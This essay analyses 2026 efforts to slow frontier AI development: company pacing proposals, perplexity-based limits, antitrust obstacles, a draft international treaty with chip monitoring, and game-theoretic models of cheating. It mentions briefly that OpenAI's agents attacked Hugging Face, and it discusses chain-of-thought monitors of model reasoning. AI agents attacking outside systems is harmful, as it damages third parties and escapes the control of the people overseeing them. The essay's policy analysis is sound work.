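That summer, employees of several competing companies made a similar request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. In his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

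The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. Their views differed, as shown by the comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

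On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued for acting now because of the speed at which AI was helping to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

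Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This was much closer to Osgood's scheme than the June statement was, because outsiders would notice if no evaluators arrived, Anthropic gave up little, and a rival knew exactly how to respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which published its findings the following month. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

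No one responded as readily to the request to slow down. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The promise that companies had matched required little of them, so it is little evidence of whether they would match a more demanding one.

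### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a system of industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

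The accord did spread the idea behind Amodei's first step. It recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Six companies and a president who opposed guardrails had therefore accepted in principle what one company had begun on its own 17 days earlier. The Hugging Face attack was probably at least as important as Anthropic's example, since it gave every signatory a reason to look careful. Altman later described the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices, a much looser commitment than a limit on development.

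### A waiting period of fourteen days

In the November essay, Amodei moved from general pacing to a specific proposal, a law that would stop developers from using a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment and might lengthen the period later. Work on safety and security would be exempt.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that once AI systems begin improving themselves, they might need six more generations to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Fourteen days for each generation would add twelve weeks, compared with about 12 to 18 months from the waiting period that Amodei wants from Congress.

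Osgood recommended a small first step, so its size is not a fault if larger steps follow. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot easily see whether the step has been taken. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities. An embedded evaluator could check this, but the public could not. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is no easier to confirm, because nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus in October had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. It takes this as evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble.

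### What perplexity measures

On 22 November, Pachocki made the most specific proposal for a joint limit in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He proposed defining that level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability *q*, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another. The losses are 0.69 and 1.39, the log-perplexity is 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.8. On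 average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Developers calculate this on text that was not in the training data, after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own program code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the log-perplexities OpenAI published. The two middle columns follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

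| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
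| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Further major capabilities, which he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly produced abilities nobody foresaw. A hacking test measures only an ability someone thought to test, and models soon score too high for it to be useful. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, should remain informative for longer. He also fears that AI could discover much better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, before researchers learn to monitor the resulting models.

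### The flaws of the measure

Pachocki admits four weaknesses in perplexity scores. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. A perplexity score does not correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, a smaller fall in perplexity may bring a larger gain in ability.

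A perplexity limit's omission of later training is especially serious. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems and work as agents. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. This is probably why Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but he does not name the other measurements.

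Companies usually want to report the best score they can, but a limit would also give those close to it a reason to make their models look worse. A company could train a model on less code, for instance, and get a poor score on OpenAI's test without making the model much weaker at biology or persuasion. Inspectors would need a varied set of secret test texts and access to the models themselves.

### Whether rivals have accepted

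Microsoft came closest to following OpenAI, matching its openness but not accepting a limit. The head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model divides the text. Microsoft also promised to keep sharing its progress in pretraining.

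Pachocki did not name a first threshold, so rivals had no specific limit to accept. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open who would verify compliance. His example of a safety milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. He did not say how good the successor would have to be. Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low perplexity score does not prove a model accurate, according to PYMNTS.

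Anthropic had published no scores by early December. It has said that it prefers tests of capability, and thezvi also suggests a legal reason. Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after its share listing, and investors might sue over a new figure missing from its prospectus. In the same prospectus, Anthropic said that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

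OpenAI took a real first step by publishing figures that help competitors see how far ahead it is, but this could also make the race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks, so a company that publishes its score should ideally get its competitors to accept a limit in return.

### Competition law

American law may forbid companies to agree on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to restrict output are one of these kinds, and a joint pause could count as one because the companies would be agreeing to develop and sell less for a time.

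The legal risk depends on the design of the scheme, and Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause together is the riskiest version. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

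A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap work could endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

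Osgood's clear request can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a public call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. Valassis settled the case, although the rival had not agreed to anything. A chief executive who announces that his company will slow down if its competitors do is making a somewhat similar offer, though about safety rather than prices.

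Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by cooperating on safety research while each sets its own schedule, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recommends. But this gives up the shared schedule, which is the part Amodei most wants. He acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and mentions government mediation or waivers from competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could also issue guidance on when safety agreements are acceptable. A law ordering every developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

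### Who gains from stopping now

Agreements between rivals to hold back draw suspicion under competition law because the leading firms often benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects that Anthropic was winning it when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to list its shares only days before the June statement.

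Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. If every developer stopped on 1 January, the leader would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. A fixed ceiling on capability would let rivals catch up. If developers agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI, at about 0.76, would probably get there before Microsoft, at 0.819, and then have to wait while Microsoft caught up. Anthropic's waiting period also mainly affects leaders, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. Of these proposals, the simultaneous pause that Anthropic described in June would do most to preserve its position, and the later ones are harder to explain as attempts to do so.

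A ceiling could still favour the largest companies in other ways. David Sacks argued that they absorb the costs of compliance more easily, and they could also keep selling the models they already have.

### Outsiders and cheats

Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed the accord. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first, so the slowdown would use up some of the American lead. If an American developer trained two frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, it would wait four to six months a year in total. Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. The lead would shrink by less than the time spent waiting, since only AI-assisted work on capabilities would stop and Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Even so, the arrangement could not continue for many years without China.

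The offer to China is also hard to recognise as conciliatory. Amodei wants safety talks but also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls, so China would be asked to slow down while its rival kept the main advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Osgood would have advised starting with a step that China valued. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

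None of the 2026 proposals that companies have put into practice carries a penalty. A developer that broke the accord would risk embarrassment, and one that ended its waiting period early might receive a critical report from its evaluators. The usual sanction in conditional restraint is that the others stop holding back. That worked reasonably well for nuclear tests, because a government that resumed testing mainly threatened its opponent. An AI developer that resumes a dangerous training run to punish a rival also exposes itself and everyone else to the risk that made it pause. The rival may therefore doubt the threat, and carrying it out would put both companies back in a race.

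## What a binding agreement on AI would need

Unlike the voluntary limits of 2026, several laws on AI carry penalties, but few of them reach developers in more than one country.

### What already binds developers

The European Union's AI Act has the longest reach, since it also covers foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Extra duties begin when training a model takes 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The law presumes that such a model carries a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

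These powers depend on Europe's value as a market. The EU can do little about a company that trains a dangerous model in America or China and uses it only for its own research there.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws can cover companies based elsewhere, but neither limits what a company may train.

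The federal government tests some new models before release through CAISI, but developers take part voluntarily. Congress had not given the government the power to block training or release when Amodei called for it in November. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that officials can use export controls instead, but these restrict who may use a model and don't stop the company from building it.

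The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed, but China took no part in drafting it. The convention binds only governments that ratify it and takes effect after five have done so. Those governments must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but they may exempt national security, and each decides how to apply the rules to private companies. The convention does not limit the training of AI or provide for inspectors.

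The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, along with the channel for reporting incidents. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The September announcements set no limit on what companies may train.

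### What a treaty would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Its main limits apply to training, and people could keep using existing AI.

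| Operations in the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, when retraining a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |

The draft's upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. The EU's extra duties begin at ten times the limit.

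Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its capabilities before training. Developers also can't measure a model's perplexity until the model exists. Inspectors can, however, estimate before training how many operations it will take.

Because training methods keep improving, the members would also have to keep lowering the limit. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to hold capability constant. By then, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a forbidden training run in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation at once.

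The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would ban or monitor work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. American law provides a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen.

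To check compliance with the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. But they also count about 70,000 attendees at the leading conferences, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. This is the weakest part of the draft, and without the research ban the limit on training would lose most of its effect within a few years.

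### Finding the chips

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. The draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

The threshold of 16 chips fits the limits on training. At a realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train small models freely but would struggle to train one of the forbidden size.

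A government that wanted to cheat could hide more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the same efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the forbidden amount of computation in under 12 days. A secret project of that size could not match the largest models of 2026, which take far more computation, but it could break the treaty repeatedly.

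New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would struggle to sign as a state because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

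Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips with reliable built-in controls would reduce the need for visits, but they are two to five years away, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues consider most relevant.

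In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so their draft let inspectors concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. METR has since found that AI nearly doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress, which undercuts that assumption. A treaty written now would probably also have to restrict the use of the strongest existing models. That is harder to check, because an inspector would need to know what people were asking a model as well as whether it was running.

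### Who inspects, and who can refuse

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge. The council would act by consensus and at first have only two members, the United States and China. A technical body would run the daily monitoring and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

A government that suspected another of hiding a site could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a place the other had not declared. The accused government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

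The Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, however, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it, but members have been reluctant to use the procedure.

Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would pass them everything it learned, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. Members would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. The other side could then at least infer from a veto that something was wrong. This only partly addresses the fear of secret projects, because a suspicious veto is weak grounds for ending a treaty.

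### After a breach

A member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include hacking to cause sabotage, seizing chips and launching military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

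These rules might work against a small country. But a finding against the United States or China would need the accused government's vote, so the other country would have to act alone.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a plan in which each state would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. The essay argues that this threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons.

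The two countries may still be tempted to sabotage each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game that they play only once. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but in the stable outcome, each sabotages the other. A treaty could make sanctions easier to coordinate by giving everyone the same evidence, but it would not make it safe for either power to bomb the other's data centres.

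### How the limits end

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still attack it if it began to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. A great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to surrender its chips. They mention alternatives that would not depend on its goodwill, such as switches that let each of the two governments shut down the other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence.

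In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that no such switches exist and asks how a limit on computation should end. Finke examined eight precedents, including nuclear, naval and environmental agreements. They have rules for a member that wants to leave, but none specifies what members would have to achieve before the whole treaty could end.

An AI treaty needs such a test because most governments would accept the limits only as a way to gain time. Finke wants a test that tracks the real danger, that everyone can check, and that leaves governments some freedom. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but shows nothing about whether AI has become safer. Counting accidents is also fairly easy, but a period without accidents under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen if the limits were lifted. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could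 also cause an accident deliberately.

Progress in safety research would track the danger best, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If the first result had counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the treaty would have ended too soon.

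Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and writing the test later. The ozone treaties offer a partial model, since governments agreed to study the problem in 1985 and adopted limits two years afterwards. The two proposals compare as follows:

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | Five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits |
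| If members disagree about the future | The limits stay | The members may agree to a two-year extension; otherwise the treaty ends |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | Hand over or disable large chip clusters | None specified |

The second row matters most. The MIRI draft lets a government keep the limits by refusing to change them, while Finke's proposal lets a government end them by waiting five years and then refusing to agree to anything. The MIRI draft suits people who think the danger will last for decades, but Finke's proposal would be easier for a doubtful government to sign.

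The notice periods differ because they protect different countries. Finke worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly catch up, and chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI. A member would then have time to respond before the outsider finished building. Scher and colleagues prefer a long notice period because they want to protect the remaining members from a country that leaves.

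### Why restraint weakens near the end of a race

A treaty also has to hold when states believe that one of them is about to win the AI race. In October 2026 RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examined two rival states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across intellectual work. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. The two then choose repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives.

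A much simpler rule, which is an illustration and not RAND's own formula, shows why time matters. Suppose that a state gains *G* by cheating, that its rival detects this with probability *p*, and that a detected cheat loses *L* in each of the *T* periods left before AGI arrives. Cheating does not pay if

*G* < *p* × *L* × *T*

Suppose a party gains 6 by cheating, has a 50% chance of being detected, and loses 1 in each remaining period if it is. With 20 periods left, the expected loss is 10, which exceeds the gain, so restraint holds. With 8 periods left, the expected loss is only 4 and restraint fails. Inspectors who caught 80% of cheats would restore it by raising the expected loss to 6.4. But with 5 periods left, even a cheater certain to be detected would lose only 5, which is less than the gain.

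RAND also concludes that inspections deter cheating less as AGI seems to come closer, because less time is left to punish it. At that point, only penalties or rewards that continue after AGI arrives might deter cheating. In the illustration, suppose both states were due to receive a share of AGI's benefits worth 8, and a state caught cheating would forfeit its share. With five periods left and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating would be 6.5, which is enough to deter it. But a state that cheated and built AGI first might be too powerful to punish, and might not need the share. RAND advises governments to set up such arrangements early, while they can still punish cheating in other ways.

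Fear of disaster helps to some extent, because a state that thinks its own secret project could end in catastrophe has less to gain from it. If that fear cut the gain in the example from 6 to 3, restraint would hold with 8 periods left. But RAND finds that fear alone will not stop a state that cheats mainly to develop the technology first.

The most immediately useful part of RAND's analysis concerns domestic oversight. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. A register of chips, licences for large training runs, audits and incident reports would all give it evidence. State laws in California and New York require some of these reports but do not require licences. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to require more openness about automated AI research and to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

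Each state may also hesitate to build this oversight because it doubts that the other will. RAND finds that this doubt can prevent an agreement that both would prefer. The outcome depends on the burden on whichever state finds openness harder, so the United States might gain by helping China pay for monitoring or by developing methods that reveal less. Trusted hardware, for instance, might confirm that a data centre had stayed within the limits without revealing its data. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for faster work on verification between parties that distrust each other.

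### Technology in return for restraint

A country that is behind in AI has little reason to accept a limit that preserves its rival's lead. The leading country could offer it something in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a bargain for AI. Two states do research, which costs money, produces useful discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Eventually one discovery is transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

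If the leader shares its technology in return for the follower agreeing not to race, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets useful technology for free and avoids repeating the leader's accidents. Offering money instead would often work less well, because the follower would fall further behind while it was being paid, until the leader had no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the money. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten to race again.

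When ordinary discoveries are valuable, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. A leader three discoveries ahead prefers not to share because it will probably win anyway. Only a gap of two produces a deal. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead would provide that leverage, but it could also give the United States less reason to make an offer.

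The bargain can sometimes work without verification, and Stafford and Trager test this in two ways:

- The leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower may still comply if transformative AI seems many periods away, or if accidents are likely or costly, because secret research is then an expensive gamble.
- The follower cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader can share one discovery on fixed dates instead. This works for some cases in which discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and any one of them is unlikely to be transformative.

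In each test, only one side is unable to monitor the other, so the results do not show that two states could manage without any monitoring. Both results also depend on transformative AI being fairly distant. A promise to share technology is worth much less if the next discovery may decide the race, which is consistent with RAND's finding about the approach of AGI.

The nuclear precedent gives moderate support to the idea of offering technology to countries that join an agreement. The first American and Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered other countries little, and several that could build a bomb objected. The two governments then added a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, even though joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so.

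For AI, the follower would be China, and it is hard to imagine any Chinese government accepting that the United States will reach transformative AI first. The bargain would also leave the United States free to continue, so it offers nothing to people who think nobody can yet build superintelligence safely. The MIRI draft avoids both problems by requiring everyone to stop. As a reward for joining, members would keep the right to own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, which outsiders would lose.

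### Slow talks, concentrated power and lost benefits

The START talks took nine years. If talks on AI took as long, and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit on computation proposed at the start would by the end allow models that would need almost 20,000 times that much computation with today's methods.

Governments could begin with easier steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two countries then set up secure communications, warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. Limits and inspections follow, and other countries join along the way. The incident channel announced in September is a small part of this path.

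The United States and China could start without waiting for everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that the two countries together would probably have a couple of years before the next country caught up, far longer than the United States would have if it stopped alone. They could use those years to bring in the others. But chips keep spreading and governments may build secret data centres, so each year of talks makes the eventual treaty harder to verify.

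A treaty could also give too much power to those who run it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the rules for every member without asking the others, and they would decide who else joined the Council. Their agencies would monitor researchers around the world. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from a doubtful danger. Adding more governments to the Council would make power less concentrated, but each would bring another veto.

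The last objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI, including medicines that might have saved them. The draft treaty would let people keep using today's models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues still accept that the treaty would mean giving up valuable technology.

By Carlsmith's standard, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. If that standard applied every year, a 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by 2 to 20 points in total. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues often use, could justify a halt of that length by the lower standard but not by the higher one. A five-year halt would have to lower the risk by 0.5 to 5 points, which is much easier to defend.
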